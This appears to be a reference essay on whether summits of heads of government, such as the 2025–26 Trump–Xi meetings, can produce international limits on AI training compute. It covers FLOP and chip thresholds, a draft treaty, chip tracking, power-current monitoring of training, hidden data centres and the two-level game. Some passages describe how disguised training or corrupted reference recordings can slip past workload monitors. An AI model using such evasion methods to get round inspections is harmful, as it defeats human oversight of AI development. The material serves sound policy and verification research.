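# Summits of Heads of Government and the International Control of AI Computing Power and Training

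## Summits, international rules and AI computing power

Presidents and prime ministers now discuss advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in person, and several research groups have proposed that governments agree limits on the computing power that goes into building it. It is unclear whether the meetings bring such limits any closer, and the events of November 2026 point both ways. On 19 November Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). He met Xi Jinping the same day. On 20 November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.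 No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for advanced AI.)

Trump may object to worldwide rules but not to a bargain between two powers, or he may give up so little in an unwritten understanding that we can't infer from it what he would sign. Either way, the understanding as Bessent described it concerns the use of AI in war and sets no limit on computing power.

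### Why proposals aim at computing power

People in the field call computing power "compute". It is one of three technical inputs to an AI model, beside data and algorithms, and developers need most of it for the training run. In a training run, computers set the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) by calculating over a very large body of data. The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total is a simple product:

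total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations per second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The run comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With twice as many chips, it would take roughly half as long. A compute threshold, the level above which a rule applies, can therefore be set as a total amount of FLOP or as a number of chips. A limit on FLOP caps the size of a run however long it lasts, while a limit on chips caps only the speed, so a developer could still reach a large total by running the chips for longer.

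The main argument for regulating compute rather than software is that compute is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make it useful to regulators. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas anyone with an algorithm or a trained model can copy it for almost nothing. Inspectors can count chips and look up their performance, and very few firms make the chips.

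That last property still held in 2026. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A United Nations scientific panel also found that the United States has roughly 75 per cent and China 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A rule that only the American and Chinese presidents accepted could therefore in principle cover about 90 per cent of that capacity.

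Even if computing power is easier to regulate than software, regulating it is not easy. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but it had identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent. Some of that gap comes from the method, since Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources. A government with inspectors and intelligence agencies would presumably locate more. Other limits seem harder to remove. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that some specialised models could be dangerous although they need little compute, and that better algorithms and hardware make a given ability cheaper to reach. Running a single copy of a finished model also takes far less compute than training it. Rules on compute therefore affect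 who can build the largest models much more than what people do with copies of them.

### What a summit is

A summit is a meeting of two or more heads of state or government. The simplest kind is a single bilateral meeting, but summits can also form a series. Trump and Xi's talks in South Korea on 30 October 2025, their first in person for six years, began a series, with further meetings in Beijing in May 2026 and Washington in September, as The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) recounts, and then in Shenzhen in November. A series gives officials a date to work towards and lets leaders return to what they left unfinished.

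Multilateral conferences bring many leaders together. The Group of Seven met at Évian in June 2026, and the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) meet every year. These conferences give a hearing to governments with few chips of their own, but they cannot make a large power agree. The day before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had said that international frameworks for AI were overdue, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Leaders also use these conferences to hold bilateral meetings, which sometimes matter more to them. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that Trump met Xi in South Korea in 2025 and flew home before the APEC leaders' session, where Xi proposed a world organisation for AI.

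Most of the work on a summit happens before it. Each leader has a sherpa, an official who negotiates the results on the leader's behalf in the preceding weeks or months. The name comes from the Himalayan guides who help climbers to the top. The sherpas exchange drafts, agree on what they can, and leave open the points they have no authority to concede. The leaders settle those points or drop them, and officials then carry out what was agreed.

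The trade talks of October 2025 followed this sequence closely. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, acted as sherpas, though both were far more senior than usual for that role, and reached a framework in Kuala Lumpur. Bessent said that the two leaders would decide the final terms, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν για τις σπάνιες γαίες*. A few days later the presidents met and formally approved what the negotiators had brought them, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). The United States would lower tariffs on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, and China would pause for a year its latest restrictions on exports of processed rare earths. Xi then asked both sides to settle the follow-up steps as soon as possible.

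Following up on a summit can take much longer than the summit itself. After the Washington meeting of September 2026, Beijing revealed that the Chinese and American militaries were planning a memorandum on preventing accidents. In November officials were still trying to finish it, slowed by differing views within the American administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

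Talks between ministers or experts without their leaders are not summits. While Trump was in Shenzhen, a working group of the two militaries was meeting in Shanghai to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters between their forces. The UN panel that compared the two countries' computing power consists of 40 experts, and its chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. An expert can say whether a limit on chips is workable, and a minister can usually negotiate one within instructions, but neither can decide that the country will accept it. Organisers use the word "summit" more loosely. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, calls its yearly AI event a summit, and the 2026 programme included a workshop on benchmarking AI models.

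### Regimes, and six levels of outcome

Limits on AI computing power and training would need an international regime, meaning a lasting set of rules and the bodies and procedures that apply them. Such a regime exists for nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states have promised not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks those states' nuclear material. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement along similar lines, into the rules that the parties accept, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical means of checking compliance.

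No regime of this kind exists for compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places the international proposals at a conceptual or early negotiating stage, and argues that they depend on tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet reliable enough. One meeting of leaders will not supply all this, so it is more useful to ask how far a summit got than whether it succeeded. The following scale is this reference's own and not an established measure.

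1. A statement, in which leaders declare a shared view or intention. The understanding on humans in military decisions belongs here. Neither government has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.
2. A channel, through which governments agree to communicate. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House gave no starting date and did not make clear which incidents would justify its use, according to another Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).
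3. A standing body, which goes on working between meetings. In July 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, the body that Xi had promoted at APEC.
4. A defined obligation, which says who must do what, how much and by when. China is to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet's verb seems to have been "plans", which is weaker than a duty, but the quantity and the years are there. For AI, the equivalent would be a promise to train no model above a stated number of FLOP.
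5. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps the agreement. The Atomic Energy Agency's inspections are the standard example.
6. Compliance, meaning that the parties in fact do what they promised. This can be hard to judge even where the promise looked clear. China agreed in October 2025 to pause its newest restrictions on rare earths, yet in September 2026 the two governments were still working on American complaints of shortages, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Whether China had fallen short depends on whether it had promised to suspend certain rules or to keep up a certain flow of shipments.

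The levels need not come in this order. Trump and Xi settled tariff rates to the percentage point in October 2025, but they did not charter a standing body, the Board of Trade, until the following May in Beijing. In September the two sides reached consensus under the board on lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction. In November the initial readouts (governments' own published accounts of a meeting) still gave no date for the reductions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. So a standing body may follow an obligation, and its existence does not mean that the next obligation will take effect soon. A higher level is not always more useful either, since a telephone line that someone answers during an emergency could do more good than a precise obligation on a minor subject.

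### Judging a summit's effect

A summit does not necessarily cause the agreement that follows it. Leaders dislike leaving without an agreement, and they tend to meet when a deal is already close. Agreements would then cluster around summits even if the summits contributed nothing to them.

Officials appear to have largely arranged the incident channel before the Washington summit confirmed it. Reuters reported on 21 July 2026 that the American and Chinese governments were planning a dialogue on AI, according to Asia Times (2026). InfoCom reports that Bessent worked on the channel in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced plans for the channel before the presidents met in September.

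However, the Chinese foreign ministry had already said in May, after Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on it, according to South China Morning Post (2026). The officials who prepared the channel over the summer may therefore have been acting on their leaders' request from the spring. When summits are held in a series, preparing for one also means following up on the last, so it is hard to say which meeting, if any, deserves credit for the channel.

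Scheduling a summit may also prompt agreement before the leaders meet. Officials who know that their presidents will meet on 24 September have a reason to finish a text by the 23rd, and without the summit they might not have finished it at all. The timing of an announcement alone therefore does not prove whether the summit was needed to produce it.

The opposite bias is also possible. If leaders step in mainly where officials are stuck, summits will get the hardest problems, and their failures will make them look less useful than they are.

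Observers disagree about the Trump–Xi meetings, and counting the agreements reached cannot settle the disagreement. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said after the Shenzhen meeting that summit diplomacy was unlikely to change the substance of relations between the two countries. Analysts cited by CBS News also saw no breakthrough at the Washington meeting, but thought the working groups it produced could keep disputes from escalating. Deciding between these views would require knowing which issues were still open on the eve of a summit, who resolved them, and whether comparable talks without a summit had the same outcome.

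Before Trump met Xi Jinping in October 2025, the press speculated that he would approve the sale of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips to China. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that the presidents had not specifically discussed the chips, so what happened to them later cannot be attributed to that meeting. Neither government has published its drafts from the 2026 AI talks. Older summits therefore offer firmer evidence of what leaders add to an agreement, because historians can compare the negotiating papers with the final text.

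## What an agreement to limit training would have to contain

Older summits are a guide to AI only if we know what an AI agreement would require of the governments that joined it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of very capable AI. Its fifteen articles would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to do it safely, which the researchers think might take decades. They also hold that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the measures. Readers who think the risk is far smaller will find the draft disproportionate, but it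 is still useful because it specifies numbers and procedures that vaguer proposals leave open. The researchers describe many of the numbers as guesses.

### Parties, thresholds and chips

The United States and China would run the agreement together through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit further members. They would also appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work. Other states would have a practical reason to join, because members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision but would normally refuse to sell any to outsiders. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates its place in the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest following the precedent of its nuclear facilities, which Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect even though it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation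 Treaty.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. These limits are low, since by the drafters' count between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train larger successors.

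There is also a limit on chips, measured in H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Other chips are converted to "H100-equivalents" according to their speed. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would approach the limit. Each government would have 120 days to register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of such chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them.

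### Why a limit on FLOP needs a limit on chips

The reason for having both limits is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed. The time needed to reach the ban is then:

1,000 chips: 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

16 chips: 10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

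| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |

An inspector in an undeclared building can count the chips but cannot see how many operations they performed last month. If the agreement limited only FLOP, the owner of 1,000 hidden chips could exceed the limit with a 29-day training run, perhaps before anyone had reason to look. With 16 chips, the same run would take longer than the useful life of most of the hardware. The limit on chips therefore covers unmonitored sites, while the limit on FLOP covers declared data centres, which hold far more than 16 chips.

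The margin is smaller than the table shows. Scher and colleagues assume faster arithmetic, using 8-bit numbers at half the chip's rated speed, and calculate 11.7 days for 1,000 chips and two years for 16.

Better algorithms weaken both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, 81 times less. Sixteen chips could then train it in about 22 days instead of five years. The run would be far below the ban and only just above the level at which inspectors have to approve it. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

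### Research, penalties and exit

Scher and colleagues would restrict the research. If governments instead lowered the thresholds every year, they would soon be looking for clusters too small to find. The draft covers methods that make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, methods for spreading a training run over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Although the limit is set in H100-equivalents, more efficient chips matter because a cluster with the same computing power would use less electricity and be easier to hide. The technical body would classify each line of work as controlled or banned, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned kind. Applied work, for example on medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

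To verify the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. However, they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without attracting attention. The ban seems the hardest part of the draft to verify, and without it the thresholds would become meaningless within a few years.

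A government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and then ask for a challenge inspection, for which the host would have to let inspectors into the suspected site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve every such inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft only partly makes up for this by giving both powers all of the technical body's data and letting them use their own intelligence services.

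Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, whether or not the host country had joined. The council would review the attack afterwards, and the parties would promise in advance not to retaliate against measured action. Neither nuclear power seems likely to sign that clause as it stands. A country wishing to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

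Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, industry would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over researchers. They also say that the political will does not exist. The most serious technical weakness may be one that grows as models improve. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. Once models can do so, governments would have to supervise the running of finished models as well as the training of new ones, which they warn would be harder and might prove impossible.

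### Lighter designs

An appendix to the draft describes how governments might reach it in stages, and one of the early stages could be an agreement on its own. The United States and China would notify each other before starting any training run above an agreed size. Once a year they would also exchange confidential accounts of their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. They would not share their algorithms or the models themselves. On the scale of outcomes, this is a defined obligation without verification.

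Such an agreement forbids nothing, so governments would give up little by signing it. A government could try to conceal a training run by leaving it off the list, but at some risk of being caught, because the other side could compare the list with what its satellites and agents had found. After a few years, each side would know something about the other's honesty, which would help if they later negotiated a limit.

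Other proposals, several of which Koopmanschap and Barten compare, keep a ban but set the threshold much higher. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s almost eight years and 100,000 of them about nine and a half months. Only an enormous site could break such a limit in a useful time, and such sites are the hardest to hide. But developers could train models with a thousand times as much computation as the MIRI draft allows. If the danger begins below 10^27 FLOP, a ban set at that level would help little, even though it is easy to verify.

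### Counting and locating the chips

Verification comes closest to being practical for new chips. Few factories can make them, so Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a monitored building. Where inspectors could not track the chips, governments could halt production. China has its own smaller but growing chip industry, so it would have to admit inspectors to its plants too.

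Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributes 1.12 million of these to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of them, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Governments can compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, but this works only to the extent that manufacturers recorded their sales honestly and buyers did not resell the chips.

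An agreement would have to establish where chips are as well as that they exist. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest locating chips once, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then watching them with cameras or devices on the chips themselves. Most of this is ordinary inspection work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would also borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify a plant's design information. A similar check could rule out hidden rooms full of chips in a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

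Inspectors would need to travel much less if chips reported their own location. Each chip would sign its reports with a secret key stored inside it, but Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Today's chips also lack the necessary software, and owners could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip-level controls that could withstand secret cheating by a capable state.

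### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors who have found a chip still need to know whether it is training a new model or running an existing one (inference). The operator could declare what the chip is doing. Some false declarations would be implausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. To check other declarations, inspectors need a measurement that the operator cannot forge, and experiments in 2026 suggest that the electric current flowing into a chip may provide one.

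Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran seventeen language models or did other work. A program that learned from these recordings distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in the recordings it learned from. Training can be recognised mainly by the pattern in the current when the chip updates the model's parameters, a step that does not occur in inference.

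The researchers then disguised the training in four ways. For each disguise, they tested a detector that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule specifically to detect the parameter update raised that rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, so a cheat would need more time or more chips.

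Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work that the operator had declared and had a program flag anything else, rather than teaching it to recognise forbidden work. The program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recordings, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Inspectors using this method need not foresee every trick, but they do depend on the reference recordings. If the operator corrupts those, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed.

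Both experiments used one chip of one type, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might manage this by acting only when many chips triggered alarms at once, as should happen during a large training run, but neither experiment tested this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves the check from individual chips to the link between the data centre and the outside world, which would leave far fewer points to monitor.

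Inspectors would also have to measure the size of a training run, which they cannot do just by telling training from inference. They would have to add up the work of all the chips over time and repeat parts of the declared computation to see whether they get the same result. These methods need more development. If they fail, a cruder one is available today. The MIRI draft requires chips whose use nobody can verify to be switched off, and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. An agreement could start on that basis, though it would leave expensive hardware idle.

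### Finding hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared sites would be the first part of verification to break down as thresholds fall. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test they cite, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

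A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like those on a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. The chip limit in the MIRI draft is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can be expected to find. Even 1,000 chips, which is also below that size, would need only 29 days to reach the amount of training that the draft bans. To find sites too small for satellites to detect, inspectors would depend on sales records, informers and the police of the country they were inspecting. The difficulty shows in the draft's appendix, where authorities are expected to register clusters of 16 chips only in the second year, although the treaty text allows 120 days.

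Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be hard to keep secret. Their estimate for satellites rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

### Is there an equivalent of naval tonnage?

Some critics think an agreement to limit training cannot work because AI offers nothing to count. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, opposes any signed agreement on the grounds that a treaty harms those who keep it if others can cheat easily. R Street argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", the measure on which the great powers based the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, because a model's number of parameters is a poor guide to its ability and a research programme that obeys the rules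 looks the same as one that breaks them.

That treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, in a ratio of roughly 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches, and a navy could build one only to replace a ship that had served 20 years. The parties exchanged inventories and listed by name the ships they would scrap. They also had to agree on how to measure tonnage, and chose the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel. The American cruiser *Pensacola* displaced 9,100 tons by that measure and more than 11,500 tons fully loaded.

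The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of a cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the powers competed to build more of them and did not agree on totals until the London treaty of 1930. Japan and Italy built cruisers heavier than they admitted, and the treaty provided no inspectors to check. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. R Street argues that by then the other navies had spent years planning around rules that Japan no longer accepted.

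Governments can count chips. A warship's tonnage did not fully measure its fighting power, which also depended on guns, armour, speed and crew, but tonnage was useful because it was hard to understate by much and rose roughly with the power people feared. FLOP and H100-equivalents relate to a model's ability in a similar way. R Street may be right about parameters, but the MIRI draft does not count them. The experiments with electric current also weaken the claim that compliant and forbidden work look the same, at least for training on a single chip.

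Still, chips are a worse unit than tons. They are easier to hide, since a hundred fit in a container, while a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch. A battleship also had only one purpose, but a chip can switch within hours from serving customers to training a forbidden model, so inspectors have to monitor how chips are used as well as count them. A limit counted in chips would also go out of date faster. Naval engineers got more out of each ton as the years passed, but nothing like 81 times more in four years. And developers may shift their effort to whatever the agreement leaves out, such as consumer hardware, as navies did with cruisers.

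R Street's objection is strongest against the research ban. R Street cites the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a vast weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, so the case is partly an argument for inspections. But an inspector learns little about either a biological laboratory or a team of AI researchers by counting what is in the room.

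### Which decisions need a leader

Much of this is work for specialists, who can settle how many H100s a new Chinese chip is equivalent to, what the register should record, where to put the cameras, and how many false alarms a monitor may raise before it is useless. They can also test sensors together on chips that hold no secrets. R Street complains that Washington put its Treasury secretary in charge of the talks with China and that Beijing had earlier sent diplomats without technical training. The complaint seems fair for questions like these.

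Specialists cannot decide to let foreign inspectors into a data centre that the armed forces or an intelligence agency uses. The MIRI draft would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but usually only a president or prime minister can overrule an agency that wants no monitoring at all. Leaders usually have to agree to penalties too. A technical committee may establish that a hidden cluster exists, but it cannot commit a country to sanctions, let alone to accepting an attack on its own territory without retaliating.

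Experts and leaders would both have a part in setting the size of the limit. Experts can tell a leader that a limit of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to verify than one of 10^24, and roughly what models of each size can do. Leaders have to decide how much lost income a reduction in danger is worth, and whether to stop their country's most valuable companies from building their next product. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

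## How a leader's authority changes what can be agreed

A leader who can decide what a country gives up can widen the range of agreements its negotiators can reach. A president or prime minister can overrule ministries that block each other, trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, and set a deadline for officials. Using this authority also has drawbacks, which can be seen even in a summit that succeeded.

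*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) examines the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, agreed to a stimulus worth 1 per cent of national product. Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980, and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. Their governments later carried out nearly all of these commitments.

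### Overruling, linking and setting a date

None of the three leaders had a united government behind him. Schmidt's own office and the Economics Ministry wanted the stimulus, while the Finance Ministry and the central bank's leaders opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let the other leaders push him into a policy he privately favoured. In Tokyo the trade ministry used American pressure against the Ministry of Finance, and American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil. Putnam concludes that the leaders would very probably not have adopted these policies without the summit, and that foreign pressure would have failed if a powerful minority in each government had not already wanted them. A president who wanted to admit foreign inspectors to a military data centre would presumably also need powerful allies within the government.

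People whom a leader overrules can still resist the decision afterwards. Carter's closest political aides kept opposing the oil promise after Bonn, his opponents in Congress kept blocking it, and he did not act until April 1979. Even then he freed prices gradually, so that they would reach world levels only by October 1981, ten months after the date he had promised. A leader with the authority to decide can also refuse terms that others would accept. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted those reservations too, but President Woodrow Wilson refused them.

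Issue linkage means making a concession on one subject depend on a concession on another. Ministers can rarely do this, because an energy minister cannot offer tariff cuts and a trade minister cannot change oil policy. Putnam gives the example of a country where most people oppose higher oil prices, but some of them would accept the increase in return for more jobs in export industries. No bargain within the country could supply those jobs, but an international agreement could if it made foreign economies grow faster. The leader would then bring home a new option without having changed anyone's preferences. However, linkage also gives everyone who loses from the added subject a reason to oppose the whole package.

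A leader's visit also gives officials a deadline. They may meet it by making real concessions, writing something vague, or saving their last concessions for the leaders. Once the trip is announced, the leader needs a result, and the other side knows it. Putnam thought Western summits had already begun to favour publicity over substance, because heads of government gain at home just from being seen on the world stage.

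A country does not always get better terms by sending its leader. Foreign governments prefer to deal with a head of government because a leader has more to offer and more support at home. Putnam says a country might bargain better through "a mere clerk", who can truthfully say that he has no authority to make concessions.

### The two-level game

Putnam describes a leader as playing at two tables at once. The leader faces other governments at the international table and, at the domestic table, legislators, ministries, companies, unions and anyone else whose consent the leader needs. A government's win-set is the set of all agreements it could get accepted at the domestic table, and a deal is possible only if it lies in both governments' win-sets.

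Domestic acceptance of an agreement can take forms other than a vote. In 1930 the Japanese armed forces had a special say over the London naval treaty, and Putnam counts that as ratification, just as he does a vote of the American Senate. An authoritarian leader therefore has a win-set too, though often a larger one. A large win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also gives the other side reason to ask for more. When Carter's secretary of state negotiated the Panama Canal treaty, he warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept it. The envoy of a secure dictatorship cannot convincingly claim a similar constraint.

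Putnam also distinguishes two ways a government may break a promise. It may cheat for its own gain, or it may fail to deliver because those whose approval it needs at home refuse. Inspectors can help detect cheating, but they cannot stop a legislature from voting a treaty down.

### A cap on training

Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating a cap on the compute used in any training run. A has the stronger AI companies, which would defeat any cap below 10^25.5 FLOP, and its security officials see no point in a cap above 10^27. B is behind and wants a low cap to slow A down. It will not accept a cap above 10^25, or one below 10^24, which would halt its own industry.

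| Stage | A accepts | B accepts | Caps both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening positions | 10^25.5 to 10^27 | 10^24 to 10^25 | None |
| A offers a trade concession | 10^25.5 to 10^27 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 10^25.5 to 10^26 |
| Groups in A oppose the concession | 10^25.8 to 10^27 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 10^25.8 to 10^26 |

At first no deal is possible, however skilful the negotiators, because the lowest cap that A can accept is about three times the highest that B can accept. A's leader then offers to lower tariffs on B's exports. B's exporters, who had no interest in AI, begin to support the agreement, and their support lets B's government accept caps up to 10^26.

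Manufacturers in A, who will lose sales to those imports, now oppose the package. To replace their support, A's leader has to win over more of the AI companies, which ask for a higher cap in return. A's minimum rises to 10^25.8, or about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With 10,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier, the possible caps had allowed training runs of between three and nine and a half months. The range is now six to nine and a half months. If A's minimum rose above 10^26, no agreement would be possible.

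Up to that point the opposition helps A in the bargaining, because the only caps still possible are fairly high. A's leader may even exaggerate the opposition. But B's negotiators do not know A's real limit, and may hold out for a cap that A cannot deliver.

Which concession A's leader offers matters as much as its size. Putnam would advise choosing one that wins over undecided people in B, since a larger concession to people who already support the agreement adds no support. By the same logic, the burden in A should fall on people whose opposition the leader can withstand. A's leader could also ask for less, for instance by making the cap a voluntary target. Both governments could accept that more easily, but it would restrain them less.

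Governments do not publish their win-sets, the ranges of agreements they could get approved at home. In 1978 the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. After talks fail, it is also easy to say that the win-sets cannot have overlapped. Putnam himself calls the two-level game a metaphor and says metaphors are not theories. Climate diplomacy is a useful test because leaders intervened at different stages of it, and several participants have described what happened.

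### Copenhagen, 2009

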